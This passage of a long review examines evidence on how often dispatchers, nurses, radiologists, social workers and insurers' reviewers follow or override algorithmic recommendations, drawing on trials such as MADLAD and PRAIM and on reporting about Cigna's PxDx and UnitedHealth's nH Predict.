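| Low (orange) | 80.3% | 67.4% |

The tool was 11 points more accurate when it was confident, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often either way. The small difference in how often they followed it could easily be due to chance. Dispatchers could not tell from the colours alone how much more often a red recommendation was right, and an 11-point difference would have been hard to learn from experience.

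Spangler and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided every red case, where it was confident, and the dispatchers' choices had been kept in the orange ones. The sickest patient would have gone first in 71.8% of shortages, almost as often as if the tool had decided every case. So about 3.5 of the 3.9 percentage points lost through overrides came from red cases.

The published figures imply that dispatchers overrode about 52 red marks and about 74 orange ones. The tool's choice was right about 44 percentage points more often than the dispatcher's in the red cases, but only about four points more often in the orange cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups are very small, and the exact figures would probably change in a larger trial. But the pattern fits the theory of overrides, which predicts that disagreeing with a tool loses little accuracy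 where the tool is weak and much more where it is strong. A dispatch centre could let its staff decide the orange cases and ask them for a specific reason before they override a red one.

### The reasons that dispatchers set aside

Dispatchers left a shortage out of the trial if outside information, such as a patient lying in the cold, would settle the choice, if the choice depended on where the patients were, or if the calls had come in more than 30 minutes apart. The 20-point figure therefore does not apply to overrides in those cases.

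These are among the best reasons to override such a tool. Suppose the model ranks a feverish man in a nursing home slightly above a woman who has fallen on an icy path. A dispatcher who sends the ambulance to the woman is using facts that the risk score does not properly reflect, and few people would call that a mistake. MADLAD's exclusions should have kept this case out of the comparison. They made sense for a trial of medical risk scores, but they removed many of the cases in which a person was most likely to be right.

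Nobody knows how many cases dispatchers left out in this way. During the trial, 12,650 otherwise eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes for an ambulance to set off, which usually means that too few ambulances were available. Dispatchers entered shortages involving 4,207 patients. Some of the rest may have been the only person waiting, and busy dispatchers may not have bothered to press the button for others.

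The remaining disagreements were mostly about how ill two people were, judging from their calls. The model received typed notes and coded answers, whereas the nurses had also heard the callers' voices. A nurse may notice that someone is breathless or frightened without typing it. Such impressions may have improved some overrides, but not enough to make up for the others.

MADLAD therefore supports following the tool when the only question is which patient sounds sicker, but not requiring dispatchers to follow it in every shortage, because that rule would also cover the woman on the icy path.

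### Limits of the full-compliance estimate

The 72.2% figure is a full-compliance estimate. No group of dispatchers in MADLAD had to follow the tool every time, and the researchers decided to do the calculation only after planning the trial. The estimate has a great advantage over most others of its kind because nearly all the patients eventually saw an ambulance crew or went to a hospital, so the researchers could compare the vital signs of the patient who went first with those of the patients who waited.

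In many other settings, the selective labels problem rules out such a comparison. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm recommended either releasing people on a signature or requiring them to deposit cash. Suppose a judge demands cash from 100 people whom the algorithm would simply have released. Nobody can observe how many of them would have missed their court date if the judge had released them. The algorithm's errors in these cases could number anywhere from none to 100, so the researchers can calculate only a best and a worst result for following it. (The figure of 100 is invented.)

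In Wisconsin, a computer randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, about half of roughly 1,900. The judge departed from it in about 25% of those hearings, and seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the algorithm every time would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting both missed court dates and new violent crimes. It would have required cash from too many people who would have caused no trouble. In Sweden, by contrast, full compliance would apparently have improved decisions.

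The Swedish estimate also has weaknesses. Crews measured vital signs when they reached each patient, which was often much later for patients who had to wait. After an override, the patient the tool had preferred may have become sicker while waiting, which would make the tool look right even if both patients had been equally ill when the dispatcher chose. Other patients may have improved while they waited. This problem affects the groups with and without the tool in much the same way, so it biases the trial's main comparison less than it biases the estimate of harm from overrides.

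The choice of NEWS also matters because Spangler and colleagues had weighted the model's risk score to behave like it. They chose NEWS partly to avoid judging the model by the same outcomes it had learned to predict. The model prioritised patients with breathing trouble, fever or infection, or general complaints of old age more often than the dispatchers did, and breathing and temperature both count directly towards NEWS. An old man with a broken hip may be in terrible pain but have nearly normal vital signs. A dispatcher who sent him the ambulance ahead of a woman with a fever would probably have made an error by this measure, although many nurses would defend the choice.

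Making the tool's ranking compulsory would also change how people in a centre work. Nurses might write shorter notes if they knew nobody would discuss the case, and the model depends on those notes. An estimate based on dispatchers who were free to disagree cannot account for such changes.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

An earlier dispatch trial found no clear benefit, even though its tool detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, it estimated the chance that the patient's heart had stopped. Dispatchers need to recognise a cardiac arrest quickly so they can tell the caller how to start resuscitation.

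When the estimate passed a threshold, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The researchers told dispatchers to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately if they accepted an alert, but dispatchers were free to ignore it.

Among the cardiac arrests that the software detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5% without it (304 of 336). The difference was not statistically significant. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest with or without the alert, some 20 seconds longer than the software.

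The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. Across all the calls that the software processed, it recognised 85.0% of arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The trial enrolled only the arrests that the software recognised, and dispatchers seem to have found those easier to recognise than the rest.

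Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, because fewer than one in five was correct. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool did not explain its predictions, so a dispatcher could not check which words had triggered an alert.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had heeded every alert, including the hidden ones. They would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group that saw the alerts and 32 in the group that did not. They would also have sent 1,519 more full responses to people whose hearts had not stopped, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%.

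Acting on every alert is worthwhile if missing a cardiac arrest on the phone is more than about 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary full response. Many people would accept that trade, since a patient in cardiac arrest will die without rapid help. But some of the 54 patients would have died anyway, and each unnecessary response occupies an ambulance and a doctor that someone else may need. A dispatcher who ignored an alert would usually have been right that the patient was not in cardiac arrest, even if ignoring all such alerts was the wrong policy.

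The trial could not test that policy because the researchers excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls they had randomised. They excluded most of these because the national registry showed that no cardiac arrest had taken place. They had planned the exclusions beforehand, and seeing an alert should rarely affect whether a patient's heart has stopped, so the two remaining groups were probably still comparable.

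The analysis included only correct alerts, so every override counted as a mistake. It left out cases where dispatchers rightly ignored a false alert, as well as cases where they sent a doctor because of one. The 1,519 false alerts are the total for both groups, so they do not show whether dispatchers who saw the alerts sent more unnecessary responses than those who did not. The trial also left out cardiac arrests that the software missed, where the lack of an alert might have falsely reassured some dispatchers.

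### A risk score that changed one treatment plan

In the Dutch MARS-ED trial, doctors made almost no use of a score that predicted deaths better than they did. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports the results for 1,303 adults whom internal medicine specialists saw in the emergency department of Maastricht's university hospital. The score, RISKINDEX, uses a patient's age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate the risk of death within 31 days.

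The doctors first examined each patient, made a preliminary plan and answered questions about how ill the patient seemed, including whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. For 644 patients, chosen at random, they then saw the score and could change their plan.

The score's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own answers. Yet doctors changed treatment because of the score for only one of the 644 patients. Even allowing for chance, the true rate in this department was probably below 1%. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups. Forty-five patients died in each group, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

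The score often differed from what the doctors expected. It was higher for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, about 330 cases in total. When researchers asked some of the doctors how much the score had added, the typical rating was low.

This apparent under-reliance may be partly reasonable. The Swedish tool selected one patient for one ambulance when the dispatcher had to choose. RISKINDEX gave a risk of death, and the doctor had to decide what to do about it. For example, a high score for a woman with advanced cancer may be correct without indicating any treatment that would help her, and a man with severe pneumonia may already be getting antibiotics and a bed. The doctors also saw the score only after making a plan, when they had less reason to reconsider. The trial cannot show whether they would have used the score more if they had seen it earlier or if it had recommended a specific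 step, such as a second examination before sending a high-risk patient home.

### Social workers with information the tool lacked

The nearest trial outside medicine in which human discretion seemed to add value is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For families chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the new allegation, so the team always had important information that the score lacked. Of the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A combined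 index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also slightly lower for these children (p = 0.046). Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have used the family history to make better sense of the new allegation, because the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm than similar children in the other group. No team had to follow the score, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate how the tool would have done alone. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, the teams that could use it as they chose did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

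## Records from tools in use: who overrides, and with what result

Records from tools in daily use cover far more decisions than any trial does. MADLAD, the Swedish dispatch trial, included about 126 overrides, whereas radiologists in one German study read more than 150,000 scans that software had marked as normal. But in these records, staff chose which recommendations to follow, usually for reasons that may also explain why some patients did better or worse than others.

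### Nurses who agreed with the tool and nurses who did not

Three US emergency departments introduced the same triage tool between 2021 and 2023. The main study of the tool, published by Andrew Taylor and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025, covered 174,648 visits and compared the 180 days before each department introduced it with the 180 days after. With the tool, nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to 83.1% of the patients who turned out to need critical care, up from 78.8%. The share did not change for patients who needed emergency surgery.

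Nurses did not achieve this by calling more people urgent. A follow-up by Levin and colleagues gives the number of patients at each level, from which these shares follow:

| Level | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses found more of the critically ill while flagging a smaller share of patients. Either the ranking improved or the mix of patients changed, and a study of this design can't fully separate the two. The first department started using the tool in May 2021, so its "before" period included the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when the mix of patients was different.

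The largest change was at the bottom of the scale, where nurses moved many patients from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. The 83.1% figure doesn't show whether this was safe, because a critically ill patient counts as missed whether placed at level 3 or level 5. The study also did not establish whether patients recovered better.

Nurses recorded whether they agreed with the tool's triage level and also assigned their own, so the researchers could compare nurses by how often they agreed. The news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that nurses who often agreed with the tool generally did better than it would have done alone, while those who seldom agreed consistently did worse than the tool.

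Accurate nurses will often agree with an accurate tool even if they never look at it, so a link between agreement and accuracy doesn't show that nurses get better by agreeing with the tool. In an invented example, patients are either urgent or not, the tool is right 80% of the time, and the nurses' errors are unrelated to the tool's. If two nurses ignore the tool, one who is right 90% of the time will match it in 74% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time will match it in 56%. The first would belong to the high-agreement group and the second to the low-agreement group, although the tool influenced neither of them.

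Taylor and colleagues write that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen", which would also have helped them judge when to follow the tool. Experience could be part of the explanation, since Saleem and colleagues cite research across 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found the output of such models harder to interpret. The nurses may also have seen different patients, since a nurse in a busy trauma area gets more cases on which reasonable people disagree.

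Nurses can do better than the tool only by overriding it, so the high-agreement nurses must have overridden it mostly where that helped, at least on the measures where they beat it. In the override formula, h was greater than m for these nurses and smaller than m for the low-agreement nurses.

Always following the tool would have raised the low-agreement nurses' results to its level, but it would have made the high-agreement nurses' results worse. A hospital could therefore gain by finding out which nurses' overrides tend to be wrong. It would need many cases for each nurse, and records of their accuracy before the tool arrived would help separate skill from the effect of the advice.

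Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the tool. Johns Hopkins University developed it and licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher. According to the disclosures in the follow-up, which Danaher funded, the university, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson are entitled to royalties, and both men work for another Danaher subsidiary. Taylor reports research funding from a third Danaher subsidiary. Hinson also co-wrote the *NEJM AI* study. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but no independent team has done a comparable study of this tool in other hospitals.

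### When nurses and a model both predict admission

Researchers can also learn what nurses add by asking them and a model the same question. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, did this at six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses predicted, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. The researchers compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with predictions from a model they had trained on earlier visits.

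| Who predicts | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| Model, "yes" at a 30% chance or more | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| Model, "yes" at a 50% chance or more | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% |

At the 30% threshold, the model identified about 540 more of the 9,123 admitted patients than the nurses did and made about 1,200 fewer false predictions.

The difference between them is hard to judge from accuracy, because only 19.4% of these patients were admitted. Someone who predicted that no patient would be admitted would have been right in 80.6% of cases, almost as often as the nurses, but would have missed every admission. The model's accuracy was highest at the 50% threshold, where it missed more than half of all admissions.

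Nover and colleagues then counted the nurses' answers as votes alongside the model's. This did not improve accuracy, which was 86.2% with the nurses' votes and 86.7% without them.

This is weaker evidence against the nurses than it looks, because the model's inputs already included the ESI level the nurse had assigned and the notes she had typed. The ESI level was one of the three most useful single inputs, along with age and medical history. So the model was already using much of the nurses' judgement before the researchers added the nurses' votes.

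A yes-or-no vote also leaves out how sure the nurse was. Nover and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Cameron and others in which nurses did worse than a simple score overall but better than the score when they were confident. Cameron's team suggested using the score by default and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain. The Mount Sinai researchers could not test this because they did not record the nurses' confidence. Their nurses also did not respond to the model's predictions, so the study includes no overrides.

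Predicting admission is also a different task from judging urgency. Some patients who need immediate treatment go home the same day, while someone with a leg infection may need days of antibiotics through a drip but can safely wait an hour for the first dose. At Mount Sinai, only 64.8% of patients at level 1, the most urgent, were admitted. Half of all admitted patients were level 3, mainly because that level is so common.

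The researchers wanted the predictions for planning beds, where admission is the outcome that matters. Even for this purpose, a hospital that reserved a bed for each patient the model selected at the 30% threshold would have reserved four in ten of those beds for people who did not need one. A nurse who correctly predicts that a patient will go home has not shown how long that patient could safely have waited.

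### Departures from a score that nobody had seen

Researchers can also compare nurses' decisions with a fixed standard. Milà and colleagues (2026) did so for 1.4 million emergency visits, using a score they calculated from written rules. Nurses were more likely to rate a patient as more urgent than the score indicated if the patient was white.

The researchers calculated the score after the nurses had decided, so departures from it were not overrides of displayed advice. They show how nurses used their discretion without a recommendation. A nurse who has to reject a level on the screen might behave differently.

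Some departures would have been justified, because a rule-based score leaves out much of what a nurse can see. A nurse may have raised a patient's level because he was sweating and clutching his chest, for example. But good clinical reasons could explain the whole difference only if such signs were more common among white patients than among other patients with the same score. Nurses may also have taken the same signs more seriously in white patients.

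To check whether nurses hold Black and white patients to the same standard, researchers can compare what happened to the patients whom nurses rated as more urgent than the score did. In an invented example, suppose that 20 in 100 of these white patients needed urgent treatment, compared with 35 in 100 of these Black patients. That would suggest that Black patients had to appear sicker before nurses raised their level. The test is not conclusive, because the two groups could differ in how many patients were obviously very ill, and quicker care may prevent some of the bad outcomes being counted.

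When a hospital lets nurses change a tool's recommendations, the final triage levels will be unequal if nurses override upward more readily for white patients, even if the recommendations are fair. Checking only the tool for bias would miss this, so the hospital also has to compare upward and downward overrides between groups of patients with the same recommended level.

### Mammograms that software marked as normal

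Mammography screening gives a clearer record, because many disagreements lead to a biopsy that settles whether the woman has cancer. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the scans with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference, which can recall the woman for more tests. The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of its authors worked for Vara, which makes the AI software.

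In the list of scans waiting to be read, the software tags those it rates as clearly normal. For scans it rates as highly suspicious, it shows nothing until the radiologist has finished reading. If the radiologist judges such a scan normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert. An accepted alert therefore records that the radiologist changed a decision after seeing the advice. Most hospital records can't show this.

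A radiologist who sends a tagged scan to the consensus conference makes an upward override, and one who rejects an alert makes a downward override. In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used the software for each woman. The table shows what they did:

| Radiologists' response | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a scan tagged as normal to the conference | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |
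| Accepted an alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
| Rejected an alert | 1,156 | Not reported | Not reported |

Radiologists overrode the normal tag on about 5% of the 154,891 scans that had one, and found one cancer for about every 400 overrides. The overrides also led them to recall 1,885 women who were not diagnosed with cancer, or about 94 for each cancer found. Counting only those recalls, the overrides were worthwhile if missing a cancer at that screening was more than about 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. People will disagree about whether it was. An unnecessary recall means days of anxiety and further tests, but a missed cancer may grow until the next screening, or until the woman finds a lump.

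Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of full compliance with one half of the tool, with every scan tagged as normal classified as normal and not read by a radiologist. The number of cancers found would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every scan. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. The estimate assumes that they would have read the remaining scans as before.

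The tags may also have led radiologists to miss cancers. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had rated as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 instead of 20. Such small numbers could differ largely by chance, and radiologists in the two groups did not read comparable sets of scans. But automation bias would produce the same pattern, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that normal labels may reduce recalls through this bias.

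Even if the tags did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts led to the discovery of 204, or 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, since a second radiologist also read each scan and might have noticed some of them.

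Not all of these cancers would have harmed the woman. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread out of the milk duct and in some women never do. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women than without it, and this condition accounted for about 0.6 of that increase. A record of accepted alerts counts every cancer found as a success, even if it led to surgery the woman didn't need.

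The largest gap in the evidence concerns the rejected alerts. Radiologists dismissed 1,156 warnings about scans that the software rated as highly suspicious, which may have spared hundreds of healthy women a recall. But if those scans contained cancers at even a quarter of the rate among the accepted alerts, the radiologists missed about 55 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to see who develops cancer.

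Radiologists could also avoid the advice altogether, because they chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the tagged scans in it and then switched to their usual, older software for the rest. They had practical reasons. For example, the AI viewer lacked a zoom function for part of the study, and colleagues at the consensus conference used the older software. After switching, radiologists saw no alerts they could override, so the share of alerts accepted, if used to measure trust in the tool, would leave these scans out.

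The switching also made the two groups of women different, because scans that looked more worrying tended to end up in the control group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After the researchers gave more weight to cases where a radiologist was about equally likely to use either viewer, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7. More than half of the reported benefit depends on this correction. To test the correction, the researchers applied it to a comparison that AI could not have affected, and they found almost no difference. This supports the result, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

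### When people turn to the tool and when they leave it

The German radiologists often used the software for the scans that looked easiest. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found a similar pattern among Israeli ambulance dispatchers, whose system assigns vehicles to emergencies automatically. As events became more complex, the dispatchers used the system less and chose vehicles themselves more often. The researchers point out, however, that organisations buy such systems largely to help staff with complex situations.

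The dispatchers may have been right to override the system. If a bus has overturned, for example, a dispatcher may know that the road is blocked from one side and that a second crew will soon be free, and an automatic assignment could omit both facts. Spangler and colleagues explain that MADLAD's dispatchers had to exclude such cases before the comparison began. Everyday records mix them with cases in which the dispatcher has no information beyond what the system uses.

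Alternatively, dispatchers may have abandoned the system just when they had too much to keep in mind and most needed help. People under pressure tend to return to methods they know well. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether ambulances arrived sooner after manual or automatic choices in events of the same complexity, not just how often dispatchers used the system.

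An older study of sepsis alerts, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 by Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues, reports outcomes but has a similar difficulty. It covered TREWS, a system that monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals and warned staff of possible sepsis. Saria founded a company that sells the system. The researchers looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before anyone had started antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment for how ill they were.

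This result may overstate how many lives prompt attention to the alerts can save, because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm. They probably confirmed an alert soonest when the patient had the usual signs of infection. A patient with vague symptoms, or with several illnesses that could each explain a low blood pressure, is harder to diagnose and may be more likely to die regardless of how staff respond to the alert. Staff may also have confirmed alerts faster on wards with more nurses, where patients would get better care anyway. The adjustment can correct for these differences only as far as the records capture them.

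Every patient in that comparison had sepsis, so every dismissed alert counts as a mistake. In a companion paper on the same system, clinicians confirmed only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Many of the others were presumably for patients without sepsis, who were spared unnecessary antibiotics when clinicians dismissed the alerts. The study of deaths therefore supports evaluating each alert quickly more than it supports accepting every alert.

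### Call screeners and a faulty score

Researchers can learn more when a tool goes wrong for reasons unrelated to the staff who use it. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool estimates the chance that each child will later be the subject of another report or enter foster care. Screeners see the highest score among the children in a report, and they also have the family's records and the caller's account.

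The county's rules make high foster-care scores harder to override. If any child's score is 18 or more, the screen shows that an investigation is mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. Screeners saw a score for 92.5% of reports during the period studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues.

For part of that period, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

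The screeners did not need to understand the model to do this. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the faulty inputs were about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and screeners could look up the correct history in the county's data systems. They also used what callers told them, and sent some cases for investigation despite low scores. A screener who had read about three earlier investigations would have good reason to doubt a score that suggested no history.

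This explains why the screeners did better than clinicians in many of the experiments with planted errors. The physicians in Pakistan had to find a mistake in a recommendation's reasoning, whereas the screeners had the correct facts on another screen. Doctors who used the algorithm that predicted health costs had no such check, because the error would not have been visible in any single patient's chart.

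The fault resembles an experiment because it changed the scores without changing the children's circumstances. But the errors were not quite random, since mistakes about past contact with the agency would mainly affect families who had such contact. The study shows that screeners noticed when the tool departed from its design, but not that more children were safe as a result, because the corrected score is only another prediction.

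### Why overridden cases are hard to compare

Hospitals that keep a log of overrides can easily calculate how often a decision was right when staff followed the tool and when they did not. The comparison can be badly misleading even if the log is complete and every outcome is known. Suppose that a tool handles 900 routine cases and 100 difficult ones. Staff follow it in all the routine cases, where it is right 95% of the time. In the difficult cases it would be right 40% of the time, and staff override every one and are right 60% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

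In the log, decisions will be right in 95% of the cases where staff followed the tool and in only 60% of those where they overrode it. Yet in the difficult cases, the overrides produced 20 more correct decisions than the tool would have, so a manager who reacted to these figures by forbidding overrides would lower overall accuracy from 91.5% to 89.5%. The Israeli dispatchers' manual choices would look poor in the same way, because complex events tend to go worse no matter how anyone assigns the ambulances.

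A fair comparison, like the override formula, compares the person's decision with the tool's recommendation in the same cases, but this is often impossible because outcomes are altered or missing. It is possible for the 20 cancers among scans the tool tagged as normal, because following the tool would have meant doing nothing, and biopsies showed that this would have been wrong.

Selection can also make overrides look better than they would be under a different policy. If nurses need a supervisor's signature to override a tool, they will probably do it only when they are nearly certain, and their overrides may be right 80% of the time. If the hospital then removes the signature requirement to get more good overrides, most of the added ones will be in cases where nurses are less sure, and these could do harm. Conversely, the overrides by low-agreement nurses in the US study were wrong on balance,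 but some of them may have been well worth keeping.

The usual remedy is statistical adjustment, in which the analyst matches each overridden case with others of the same age, vital signs and recommended level, and compares only those. This works if the records contain whatever led to the override. PRAIM came fairly close to meeting this condition, because the researchers knew which radiologists had read each scan and whether it had a normal tag, which largely determined who used the AI viewer.

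In triage, people often override the system because of information that is not in the records. A nurse might raise a man from level 3 to level 2 because his wife mentions that he has never before agreed to see a doctor. His chart may look identical to that of another man the nurse left at level 3. An analyst would then treat the two as equally ill and, if the first man died, count his death against the override.

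## Claims files, appeals and lawsuits: what insurers' reviewers do

Evidence about insurers' claims reviewers is much weaker than evidence about nurses and dispatchers. Researchers do not appear to have published a trial that randomly assigned claims to be reviewed with or without a tool's recommendation. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, government auditors, appeals and lawsuits.

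Claims files, appeals and lawsuits usually contain the final decision and sometimes the reviewer's instructions, but hardly ever what the software recommended, so nobody can use them to count overrides as the Swedish researchers did for ambulance dispatch. The cases are also unrepresentative, because lawsuits come from patients who believe an insurer wronged them, and internal documents mostly become public when someone leaks them or forces a company to hand them over.

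### What insurers tell regulators

Recamara (2026), in *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*, reports that 12% of health insurers in the state regulators' 2025 survey used AI or machine learning in denying prior authorizations. By comparison, 68% of individual-policy insurers were using or exploring it for approvals, although the two figures cover different groups of companies. Nearly 92% told the regulators' association, NAIC, that they had principles for governing AI, but nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias.

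The 12% may understate how much software affects denials. Suppose a program approves 800 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 200 to reviewers, with a list of the criteria it could not match for each. The insurer can truthfully answer that its AI denies nothing, but the program selected every case that a reviewer might deny and listed possible grounds for denial.

### Doctors who signed denials in batches

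In 2023 two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) to handle claims for certain low-cost tests. They relied on internal company records and interviews with former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Cigna kept a list of the procedures it accepted for each illness, and software picked out claims where the procedure was not on the list for the patient's illness. A medical director, a doctor whom the insurer employs to review claims, then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

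Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose physician suspected that vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor cited the patient's records and still repeated the error, so opening the file does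 not guarantee a better decision.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient lost care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims, which is hard to reconcile with the company's denial.

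A medical director could in principle override PxDx by declining to sign a denial. But a doctor who has not opened the file has no information that PxDx lacked, and 1.2 seconds is hardly enough to read the claim. The signature is therefore weak evidence that the denial was right. The company's spreadsheets also omit how many of the selected claims doctors chose not to deny, so they can't be used to calculate an override rate.

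Cigna's estimates suggest why nobody looked more closely. In 2014 its officials considered adding a nerve test to the list. They expected the change to turn down about 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives said processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, the usual review would have cost more than the denial saved. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Muney defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and argued that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care.

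Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. According to Crooks and Liars (2023), one of them had been referred for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and the complaint describes PxDx as a scheme to deny payments "wrongfully, and automatically". In 2025, a federal judge let parts of the case continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### A forecast and a target for staff

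PxDx gave reviewers almost no information about the patient. The dispute over nH Predict is about whether staff who had that information were free to act on it. nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Most of the patients concerned have Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, which is the US government's insurance for people aged 65 and over.

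InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news site STAT that UnitedHealth managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. For a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff could almost never extend a stay. If it applied to the average across many patients, a coordinator who gave one person three more days would have to take three days from others. Either way, a close match between forecasts and actual stays would not show that the forecasts were accurate, because managers had told staff to produce that match.

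UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict is not used to make coverage decisions. It told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is a guide for informing facilities and families about the care a patient may need. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors decide coverage (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*). This could be true even if STAT's report is accurate. A medical director might decide every case while the coordinators who follow the patients and prepare the cases work to a target based on the forecast.

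### What Senate investigators found

In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published an investigation of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, based on more than 280,000 pages of company documents. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), UnitedHealthcare denied a rising share of requests for post-acute care, which covers nursing facilities, rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals:

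| Year | Post-acute requests denied | All requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | – |
| 2021 | 16.3% | – |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 7.6% |

During these years the company was automating parts of its reviews. In early 2021 it tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it set aside for staff. Reviews became faster, and denials increased. According to a company committee's minutes, the increase came from "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning facts that counted against the request. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

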